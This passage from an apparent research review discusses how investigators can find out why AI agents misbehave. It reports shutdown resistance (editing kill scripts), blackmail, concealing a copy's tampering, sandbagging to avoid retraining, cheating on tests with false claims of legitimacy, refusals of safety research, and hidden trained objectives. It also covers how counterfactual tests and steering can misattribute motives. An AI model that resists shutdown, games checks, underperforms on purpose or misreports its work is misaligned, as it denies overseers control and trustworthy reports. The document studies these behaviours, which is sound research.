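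Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B noticed an injection in up to 54% of its coherent responses, depending on the depth of the injection, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32%. Neither reported an injection in a few dozen trials where there was none. However, Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time and Llama at most 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses were not related to the planted concept, as would be expected if it had a blurred view of that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice an effect on themselves and then invent its content.

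Lederman and Mahowald's control questions make even the detection look fragile. At many depths, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at one of the better depths, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. They think the effect is real because Qwen still reported injections to itself more often than it gave these false answers.

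The models may also detect more than they report. When a model denied noticing anything, its internal leaning towards "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal partway through the network, then dropped near the end. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), ran the test with 500 concepts on the open model Gemma 3 27B. They too found no false alarms, and detection was strongest when the model was speaking in the assistant role its developers had trained it to play. How much a model tells an investigator about its internal states may therefore depend partly on how its developers trained it.

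With only this ability, the coding agent might detect that something had skewed its work on the monitor and then name whichever cause came most easily, much as Qwen named apples.

### Strangers to Themselves

All of the favourable studies so far used special training, planted thoughts or very short answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the largest test of what ordinary models can say about their own conduct, and its results are mostly negative.

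Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, giving in to users, ability, reward hacking, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, breaches of company policy (two evaluations) and Anthropic's blackmail-style scenarios. They tested twelve model entries from six developers. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

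Each evaluation had many conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to users, each condition was an exam subject, such as law or chemistry, and the researchers measured how often the model dropped a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. A model that knows it gives in more easily on law than on chemistry would score well, even if its predictions were too low overall. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not identify the subjects where it gave in most.

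Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's answers were really about itself by asking it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model.

| What the predictor had to go on | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | An outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |
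| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | No figure | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, with the same rates) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |

Seeing the exact questions made the models' answers about themselves better predictors of their behaviour, but it helped their answers about agents in general at least as much. The difference between the two (+0.24 for themselves, +0.28 for agents in general) was too small to be reliable. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, at +0.53.

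A result like this would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing individual to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model. It was about 4% for ability, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for policy breaches. Direct self-reports on the two policy evaluations still scored only +0.01 and +0.08. With the exact questions, the models saw only the opening of these long tasks, so weak predictions there may also reflect how hard it is to foresee a long series of actions.

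The larger models did no better than the small ones at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, well within the margin of error. Written reasoning helped two of the three largest models predict their own behaviour, but it helped them just as much when the question was about AI agents in general.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they gave a generic agent. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. On ability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than the generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it deserves a little less confidence than the rest. Still,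 it suggests that the engineer could improve her question by asking what a capable coding agent would do if it couldn't meet a speed target honestly. The answer should tell her about as much as asking her own agent about itself, with less flattery.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their self-knowledge. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the gains didn't spread to other evaluations. The training also changed how the models behaved, so a model could be partly describing its earlier behaviour. The change was large in Llama 3.3 70B and small in Gemma 4 31B.

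The models may have recognised some of the study's public tests and behaved better than usual, which would distort the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar also say they cannot fully separate ignorance from misreporting. In the evaluation on misuse of tools, models flatly denied ever misbehaving when asked about themselves, but gave graded answers that carried some information when asked the same question about agents in general. In that case the models had useful knowledge about AI agents that the first-person question suppressed.

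### From predicting an act to knowing the reason

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know what they would do, while the engineer wants to know why her agent did something. But a reason such as the speed target implies predictions about what the agent would have done under a looser limit. An agent that cannot tell which circumstances change its behaviour is poorly placed to say which consideration decided what it did. The correlations measure that kind of knowledge, so the low scores give reason to doubt models' explanations.

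These findings do not settle whether a model knows its reasons for a particular act, because they concern general tendencies. A manager may have no idea how often she snaps at colleagues and still know that she snapped this morning because she had slept badly. Similarly, the coding agent might be very bad at estimating how often it takes shortcuts and yet be right about why it took this one. In its original conversation, it could also draw on the activity from when it wrote the code. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* had no such activity to draw on, because they were asked before they acted.

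Good predictions would not prove that a model knows its reasons either. Anthropic's researchers gave a clear example in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It could predict its own answer by calculating it and still give a false account of how it got there. It had learned the schoolbook explanation from people's writing and the actual method from its training on sums.

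Plunkett and colleagues make the same point about Binder and colleagues' experiment. A model that simulates its own answer learns what the answer will be but nothing about what led to it.

An agent's privileged access to its own reasons matters most when the real reason is not obvious, for instance if it wanted its logs to go unread. An outsider can identify an obvious reason, such as meeting the speed target, just as well as the agent can.

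### What would reconcile the findings

Most of the conflict between these findings disappears if models have some access to what they are computing at the moment but very little access to how they generally behave. The models in Binder and colleagues' study predicted a feature of one short answer, and those in Lindsey's study detected a pattern that was active while they replied. Blandfort and Pawar asked models for rates of behavior across many situations and got little accurate information.

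They tested this idea by giving four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its answer to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about its general behaviour hardly changed, going from +0.18 to +0.19 on average. They hypothesise that a model produces its next answer in one pass through the network, so training only has to connect that result to a report. On this account, no single pass contains the rate at which the model does something across hundreds of situations, so training can at best teach that rate as a fact.

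The models with trained preferences fit this picture less well, because they described general tendencies in conversations where they made no choice. They may have learned the description along with the habit, as Song and colleagues suspect of the insecure-code models. Or a narrow, consistent habit may be easier to report than the mixture of tendencies that ordinary training produces. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment and also ask an outside model that has seen the same choices to estimate the trained model's preference weights. If the trained model still reported them more accurately, the choices alone could not explain its advantage.

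To test whether models know their own motives, researchers could train one coding agent to care about passing speed tests and another to keep its own logs from being read, then collect cases where both make a monitor skip long logs. They would ask each agent, in its original conversation, why it did this, and have an outside model guess the motive from the same transcripts. The outside model would do no better than chance on transcripts that look alike. If the agents named the right motive more often than that, they would know something about their reasons that the transcripts do not contain. The researchers would also have to check that the agents had not simply learned to state a motive during training. They could do this by changing an agent's motive through further training that never mentions it, then seeing whether the agent's answer changes too.

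## Testing a stated reason by changing the situation

The coding agent says that it skipped the long logs to meet the speed target. The engineer can test this without relying on anything else the agent writes. She restores the files, loosens the target and gives the agent the job again. If the target was the real reason, the bug should disappear. Changing things that played no part in the decision should make no difference. Rerunning the job with one feature changed is a counterfactual test. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention is based on the same comparison.

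She needs the transcript and a copy of the files from before the job. If the agent also used live services, they may have changed since, and she may have to use a language model to imitate their replies. The rerun then only approximates what happened.

### The procedure

1. List the possible explanations, using the agent's reasoning and answers as a source of ideas.
2. For each explanation, write down what the agent would do if one feature of the situation were different. Look for a change on which the explanations disagree.
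3. Make that change and nothing else, and rerun the original situation alongside it for comparison.
4. Run both versions many times, because the agent won't act the same way every time.
5. Read the reasoning from the new runs to check that the agent took the change as intended.
6. Test the surviving explanation again with a different kind of change.

Suppose the agent skips the long logs in 60 of 100 reruns of the original job, and the engineer has three explanations left.

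| Change to the job | If it wanted to pass the test | If it wanted its own logs to go unread | If it cuts long inputs out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the limit from two seconds to ten | Stops | May also stop | Continues |
| Have the program read customer invoices instead of agents' logs | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Make the agent's own logs short and other agents' logs long | Continues | Stops | Continues |

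The looser limit is the obvious test of the agent's stated reason, but it can't rule out a motive to hide. The old monitor took nine seconds, so under a ten-second limit nobody would accept speed as an excuse, and an agent that wanted to hide would have reason to behave. The invoice test is better at separating speed from hiding. An agent with both motives might keep the bug through either change alone, in which case the engineer has to make both changes at once.

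With 100 runs of each version, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points can easily arise by chance. An investigator should ignore a fall from 60 runs to 52 but take a fall from 60 to 5 seriously. Rare behaviour takes more runs to detect. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the check on a code library in 13% of runs, so an investigator who ran the job only 20 times would have about a 6% chance of never seeing it. Even after 1,000 runs without an incident, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

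### Models that resist shutdown

The most contested use of these tests concerns models that avoid being switched off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials that the research group Palisade ran on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut down its machine. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by editing or disabling the script.

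*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to comply even if this interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

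Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's standing instructions there above a user's requests. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97%.

In Palisade's first experiments, published in 2025, models often said they had ignored the user's instruction because the developer's instructions came first. If that had been the real reason, they should have complied when Palisade moved the instruction into the developer's part of the prompt. They resisted more often instead, so Palisade thought the explanation was probably a rationalisation.

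Palisade also varied the wording to look for a survival motive. When the instructions warned that the computer held the only copy of the model and "you will never run again", every model they tried it on resisted substantially more often. A survival motive would explain this, but so would a readiness to play along with a dramatic story, and Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models.

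### Google DeepMind's re-analysis

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, rebuilt the experiment to find out why its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the maths task or at least save its progress. They suspected that two of its instructions conflicted and that it was unclear which took priority. To test this, they changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, running each version 1,000 times.

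| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The user says that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| The user adds that this comes before everything else, and that the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace this one, which they will wipe | 100% |
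| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% makes the model look more defiant than Palisade's measure would, because the team counted anything other than immediately using the command as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

Neither the threat to wipe the model nor a shutdown after the task brought back any resistance. If the model valued survival for its own sake, the threat should have done so, and the later shutdown might have. The team also gave its clearest instructions, with and without the threat, to o3 and to o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and saw no resistance in 500 runs of each. It concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour and that the experiment offers little evidence of a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference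 for survival.

The clearest instructions both set a priority and explained how to comply. The team had added the explanation because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept shutdown. The results therefore can't separate confusion about priority from confusion about method. Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than DeepMind's even in DeepMind's version of the experiment, so the exact wording mattered a great deal. The team also did not test Grok 4, the model that had most often ignored a plain instruction.

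### What obedience to a clear order shows

A critic of the re-analysis argued that the data fit another explanation better. The model may recognise that staying on is useful for almost any goal but give this less weight than an explicit order. Clear instructions would then suppress one behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it, and the model might still take another harmful step that its instructions didn't mention.

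A member of the DeepMind team answered by separating two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The narrow kind is enough to explain the results, so the team member no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the general kind.

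The critic replied that the classic argument for instrumental convergence needs only narrow self-preservation, and that a model that concludes anew in each session that staying on would help it reach its goals would be as dangerous as one with a fixed wish to survive. The two disagreed mostly about control. The team member expects that developers will be able to state overriding limits in plain language and that models will respect them, which would make narrow self-preservation manageable. The critic expects such limits to fail as models reason further ahead.

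On both accounts, the models avoided shutdown in order to finish their task. Staying on was a means to that end, as it is for the robot that stays on to fetch the coffee. The DeepMind experiment is good evidence that finishing the task was the models' goal, but weak evidence about what they would do if their instructions didn't rule out resisting shutdown.

The models that resisted shutdown may have been pursuing a goal narrower than completing the task. A commenter on Palisade's 2025 report suspected that models trained by reinforcement learning behave as though a hidden grader will score them. The commenter rewrote the instructions as scoring rules, which gave the model points for solving problems until a shutdown notice came and only for shutting down after that. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted and codex-mini, a coding model, resisted once. With an added warning that the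 model would never run again, no model resisted in more than two runs per hundred. The commenter had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the most informative. But the rewritten instructions also made clear that shutting down took priority, so this test can't show whether the models were pursuing points or trying to follow instructions.

Removing a conflict between goals has not always removed the behaviour. In its 2025 blackmail experiments, Anthropic tested models with no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, which means that being told there was no conflict had not convinced them. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish to survive,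 bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

Thorstad thinks Palisade's results are weak support for the claim that future AI systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe, because the task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the resistance came from one model, and DeepMind's clearer instructions removed it. His point about harm is the strongest, since a model might treat a shutdown that prevents a disaster very differently from one that interrupts a quiz. His point about one model holds only for the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three models resisted about nine times in ten, and people who deploy agents will often fail to give it.

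### Model forensics

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda have tried to make such investigations a discipline. They first called it model incrimination and later model forensics, partly because the aim is to clear models as well as accuse them. Their 2026 paper, *Model Incrimination*, uses six situations in which models do something suspicious. They read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test these by changing the situation, and use other methods where they help. Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments.

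Their method is easiest to follow in a set of case studies they published before the paper. In one, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review, which showed that the company's main client used the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance with something harmless, the model never added one.

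| Change to the funding email case | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Remove the ethical problem from the legal review | 35% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Say that the warning would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Remove several of the main reasons together | About 3% |
| Send the email to the company's board | 88% |
| Send it to a reporter | 29% |
| Send it to landlords | 11% |

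Ethics had the largest effect of any single reason, but an agent moved only by ethics would presumably have warned the reporter as readily as the board. The model seems to have cared most about people who were about to make a financial decision. When the researchers asked it to justify each edit, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics 84% of the time, so the reason it gave most often was not the one with the largest effect. Its account was more accurate when it had to rank its motives, since it usually put human rights first.

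In another case, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had secretly made a maths test too easy, so that nobody could use the model for autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time. When the note came instead from a human whistleblower with the same aim, R1 concealed the tampering only 7.4% of the time, which suggests that opposition to weapons was not its main motive. Other models showed a much smaller fall. R1's reasoning often included remarks such as "We are the same model". It doubted the note about as often in both versions, so the difference did not seem to come from finding its own copy more believable. The researchers concluded that R1 mostly acted to stay consistent with its earlier self. R1 deceived much less when they removed the note's last line, "I hope you understand why I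 did this".

Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using clues that were wrong 30% of the time. In 76.8% of runs it read the number from a file instead. It cheated less as the clues became more reliable, and only 8.1% of the time with perfect clues, so it cheated mostly because the honest method was difficult. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases, but it never said yes when they presented the same kind of run as someone else's.

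The researchers also followed up the case of the code library, where the same model's remarks about effort had suggested laziness. The model bypassed the check less often when the library contained fewer errors, as laziness predicts. If it had honestly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended doing so when asked about the situation from outside, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* therefore attributes the shortcuts to a real preference for less effort. The paper also concludes that reward hacking is strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones.

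It was harder to establish whether Kimi knew that it was going against the user's wishes. The researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, expecting it to prefer a narrow review if it had something to hide. It chose the narrow review no more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. But Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them, so the paper treats the question as open.

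### When a change misleads

Several of these changes had effects the researchers did not intend. In the secret-number case, they presented the task as a casual game to see whether the pressure of a formal test encouraged cheating. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but the game also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating for a different reason. Removing the pressure alone might have reduced cheating further.

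A strong reason can also hide a weaker one. Moving the company in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons, the same move reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. An investigator who had tested only the change of country would have wrongly ruled it out as a reason.

A change to the situation may also fail to have the intended effect. DeepSeek R1 sometimes answered badly on purpose when a file said that developers would remove its arithmetic knowledge if it scored above 50%. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the sentence but gave the file more weight.

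Reading the new reasoning is the main protection against all these errors, so it has its own step in the procedure. The protection is incomplete because a model's reasoning often leaves out what influenced it.

### Designing situations that separate motives

Following the researchers' guidance on building test situations would prevent some of these problems. The situation should not nudge the model towards the bad act, as the blackmail prompt did, and should leave it a legitimate way to do the job. The user's wishes should be clear enough that an aligned model would know what to do. The motive being tested should be one that training plausibly gives models, such as laziness or reward-seeking. The situation should also be realistic and allow several possible explanations for what the model does.

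Palisade's original set-up doesn't meet the requirement for clear wishes, because a model couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The monitor case meets it better. An agent that can't meet the limit honestly can say so, and no reasonable engineer would want a monitor that ignores most of what the agent does.

Tests should be realistic because models that recognise an artificial situation may draw their own conclusions about its purpose. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini 3.1 Pro takes undesirable actions in behavioural tests, and found that it often saw the test as a puzzle to be solved by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown the same tendency in the shutdown experiment. In 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of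 the real challenge. When the user had told it in advance to accept shutdown, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of the failures. Other researchers have seen Gemini models recognise which bad action a test is designed to detect and then deliberately take it.

An investigator can also test what this explanation predicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to stop it. When it had to play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. This suggests that the model distinguishes between beating a puzzle and cheating a person. In the monitor case, the engineer could add signs that real people depend on the program, such as messages from the staff who read its alarms, and see whether the agent stops skipping logs.

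A model that notices a situation is artificial doesn't always behave differently. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the funding email might be a test, but it warned investors about as often in those runs as in the others. A model that detects it is in a simulation can game the result only if it has also inferred what the experimenters are measuring.

### The dispute over o3

Researchers have repeatedly found benign explanations for alarming results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation. Anthropic investigated similar refusals in a later model and found that the model may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it. Such cases could lead researchers to expect confusion behind every alarming result, and one of the forensics researchers' own conclusions drew criticism on this point.

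The arithmetic test with the 50% limit came from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. When DeepSeek R1 answered badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, its reasoning often took the rule about the limit as a sign that the user wanted a low score, although sandbagging in this test looks like an attempt to avoid retraining. The researchers then made changes meant to remove this confusion without forbidding low scores. In one version they removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed", made the file longer and added a comment that only developers should read the part about consequences. In another, they moved that part into a record of deleted text, with a note that the rule still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. With these changes, sandbagging fell from 60.5% of runs to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3.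 The researchers concluded that confusion explained the behaviour of both models.

A co-author of an earlier study of scheming, which had used the same test on o3, objected. The critic would bet that investigators can always find some combination of changes that makes a misbehaviour disappear, even in a model trained to sandbag. The critic also argued that models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted what they were going to do anyway, so their reasoning will often look confused. Investigators who readily accept confusion as an explanation will therefore clear guilty models.

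The critic then supplied data from the earlier study, which combined different prompts with different consequences for a high score and ran each version 200 times. When a high score would lead only to an updated spreadsheet, a loss of points or a change in European regulation, o3 showed no statistically significant sandbagging under any of seven prompts. Under a minimal prompt that didn't mention deployment, the original threat still lowered its accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Under another prompt, the gap was 14.4 points when the only threat in the file was to remove its knowledge and 5.1 points when the only threat was not to deploy it.

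These results are hard to explain by confusion alone. A confused model might well read a loss of points for high scores as a hint to score low, but o3 did not. The forensics researchers accepted that the data answered their objection that the earlier study always mentioned deployment. They called their sentence about o3 an oversight and agreed that it could mislead readers, since they had never investigated o3 as thoroughly as R1. They denied searching for a change that worked, because they had designed the changes for R1 and then applied them to o3 without adjustment.

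The critic claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from wanting to be deployed, and the data support at least the weaker claim that the consequences affected its behaviour. They don't show how much of its behaviour this explains, because one side measured lost accuracy and the other counted runs. The forensics researchers also conceded that o3 might have read the comment about developers as an instruction to ignore the threat, in which case their change removed the suspected motive along with the confusion.

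### Guarding against a false acquittal

Most models obey clear instructions, so an investigator who tests only whether clearer instructions stop the behaviour will tend to conclude that the model was confused. She also has to vary the suspected motive. For o3, that means testing each wording of the instructions with each possible consequence of a high score.

| | High score leads to loss of knowledge | High score leads to something harmless |
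|---|---|---|
| Confusing instructions | Both explanations predict low scores | Only confusion predicts low scores |
| Clear instructions | Only self-interest predicts low scores | Neither predicts low scores |

The two cells where the explanations predict different results are the ones that help distinguish them. The critic's data mainly cover the harmless consequences, where o3 scored normally. The forensics researchers tried to combine clear instructions with a real threat, and o3 scored normally there too. Together, the results suggest that o3 reacted to the threat, but only when the instructions left it some room to do so. Confusion and self-interest may both have been necessary, as they would be for an employee who exploits an unclear rule but would obey a clear one.

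For the monitor, the engineer would tell the agent in some runs that the program must read every log, and leave this unsaid in others. With and without the rule, she would have the program read the agent's own logs in some runs and customer invoices in others. If the bug appears only when the rule is unstated and the logs are the agent's own, she should not attribute it to a misunderstanding.

She should settle her predictions before she sees the results, and record every change she tries, including those that made no difference. If she edits the instructions twenty times and reports only the version that stopped the bug, she has shown that she can stop it. That may be useful as a remedy, but it is weak evidence about the motive. A change developed on one set of runs and then applied unaltered to another is much stronger evidence, which is why the forensics researchers stressed that they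 had not adjusted their changes for o3.

It would also help to know how often the method attributes an action to confusion when the model had a hidden motive. Researchers can train a model to have such a motive, give it to investigators who don't know which model has it, and count how often they reach the wrong conclusion. The critic proposed contests of this kind, and the forensics researchers have suggested practising on models secretly trained to misbehave. Without such a test, investigators can't tell how reassuring a finding of confusion is.

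The prediction that Kimi would be more likely to choose a narrow review after taking a shortcut failed. This could mean that Kimi had nothing to hide or that the test was badly made. The forensics researchers advise changing one's mind very little after such a result unless there is good reason to think the test would have caught a real motive. The engineer could check this by instructing a copy of the agent to hide its logs and seeing whether her tests catch it. If they miss the copy, a clean result for the original agent is very weak evidence that it had nothing to hide.

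## Looking for the motive inside the model

The engineer can learn from reruns which circumstances change what the agent does, but not what was going on inside the network when it wrote the line that skips long logs. If she has the model's parameters, she can run the saved transcript through the model again and record the network's activity at that line. A company that only rents access to a model would need the developer's help.

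### Directions and steering

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. After each layer, the token's activation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which the next layer updates. This list is a vector, with a length and a direction, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A component for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

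Researchers can find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, with each average taken over many texts. Lindsey also used subtraction to plant the concept of "all caps". Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 6) over stories about tasks going badly and (2, 2) over stories about tasks going well. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8). To measure how far a new activation h = (10, 0) extends in that direction, researchers multiply the matching numbers in h and v and add the results, which gives 10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 6.

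As in the Othello work, researchers then check whether the model uses what they have read, here by adding or subtracting the direction while it runs. This is steering:

h′ = h + α·|h|·v

Here |h| is the activation's length and α sets the size of the push. With α = −0.25, the activation in the example becomes (8.5, −2) and its reading falls from 6 to 3.5. If a behaviour such as cheating then becomes rarer, the direction probably affects it. A large push in any direction might disturb the model, so researchers also try random directions for comparison.

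### The "going badly" study

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used steering to test whether language models, like people, cheat more when a task is going badly. They had models write 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or tracing a software fault. The stories contained no cheating, and the prompt forbade emotional words and any direct statement of how the task was going. The difference between the stories in which the task went badly and those in which it went well gave a direction they call task badness.

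To check the direction, the researchers told the models that their fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures up to about ten, then levelled off. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction was not just tracking large numbers.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other. The agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests, which its instructions forbade. Over the ten turns before an agent cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, while in honest runs it rose by 0.2 percentage points. After the agent cheated, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. Honest runs that kept failing ended at 5.6%.

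No particular level set off the cheating. Most honest runs (73%) at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative. In a randomly chosen pair of one cheating and one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise about 77% of the time.

Steering had a large effect on a task where the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time.

| Dose subtracted (share of the activation's length) | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction after a failed test, in honest runs |
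|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No figure |
| 12.5% | 83% | No figure |
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

At the 25% dose, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts. Subtracting a direction for desperation reduced cheating only to 64%, and a random direction left it unchanged. On another task, where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding task badness raised the rate to 87%.

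The largest dose made the agent repeatedly report, in 13 of 20 runs, that the tests had passed just after it received a message that they had failed. The same model still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, but there it was correct to believe that it had passed. A developer who checked only for cheating and for success on solvable tasks would have considered the treatment a complete success.

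The pattern was weaker in the other two models. On problems with a forbidden function that returns the answer, task badness in GPT-OSS-20B separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. Subtracting it lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise the rate. Gemma-4-31B resembled Qwen on the contradictory tests, but with smaller effects. On a business task where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, steering made no difference, perhaps because the instructions did not make clear whether copying was forbidden.

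### Whether such a state is a motive

Task badness does not meet the working definition of a motive, because the agent was not trying to make the task go badly. It was more plausibly trying to get a passing result. Task badness affected how willing it was to cheat to get one.

It might instead be the belief in Davidson's pair of desire and belief. An agent that wants to pass and believes honest work will almost certainly fail has a reason to cheat, because it has little to lose. This fits the results at the largest dose well, since cheating vanished when the agent believed it had already passed. But that dose also made the model worse at mathematics, so the result is hard to interpret.

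At the 25% dose, the model cheated much less although its view of its chances hardly changed, which suggests that something other than its reasons was contributing to the cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the direction into a part that resembled negative emotions and a remainder that was more about the task. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. So the state works partly like tiredness, which can change what people do without being one of their reasons. This could be true even if the model feels no distress.

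The agent's own explanation can leave out such a cause. When steered in either direction, Qwen justified editing a test with reasons such as a typo in it. Steering changed how often the model cheated, but not the kind of reason it gave.

It is uncertain how much the state matters without steering. The effective doses were about ten times the natural rise before a cheat, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think natural variation in the state probably accounts for only part of the cheating. In the monitor case, a rise after several failed speed tests would suggest that the agent turned to the shortcut under pressure. An agent that had wanted its logs to go unread from the start would not have needed to fail first, though an agent could also have gradually formed that aim later.

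### The hidden-objective audit

The "going badly" researchers knew which state they were looking for, but *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a motive nobody had described to them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. The study listed 52 biases, including a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

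Marks and colleagues could use the other five biases to tell whether their model had an objective or only a collection of habits. A model with 47 separate habits would have had no reason to exploit these five, but theirs did exploit biases it had only read about, as it would if its goal were to please the reward model.

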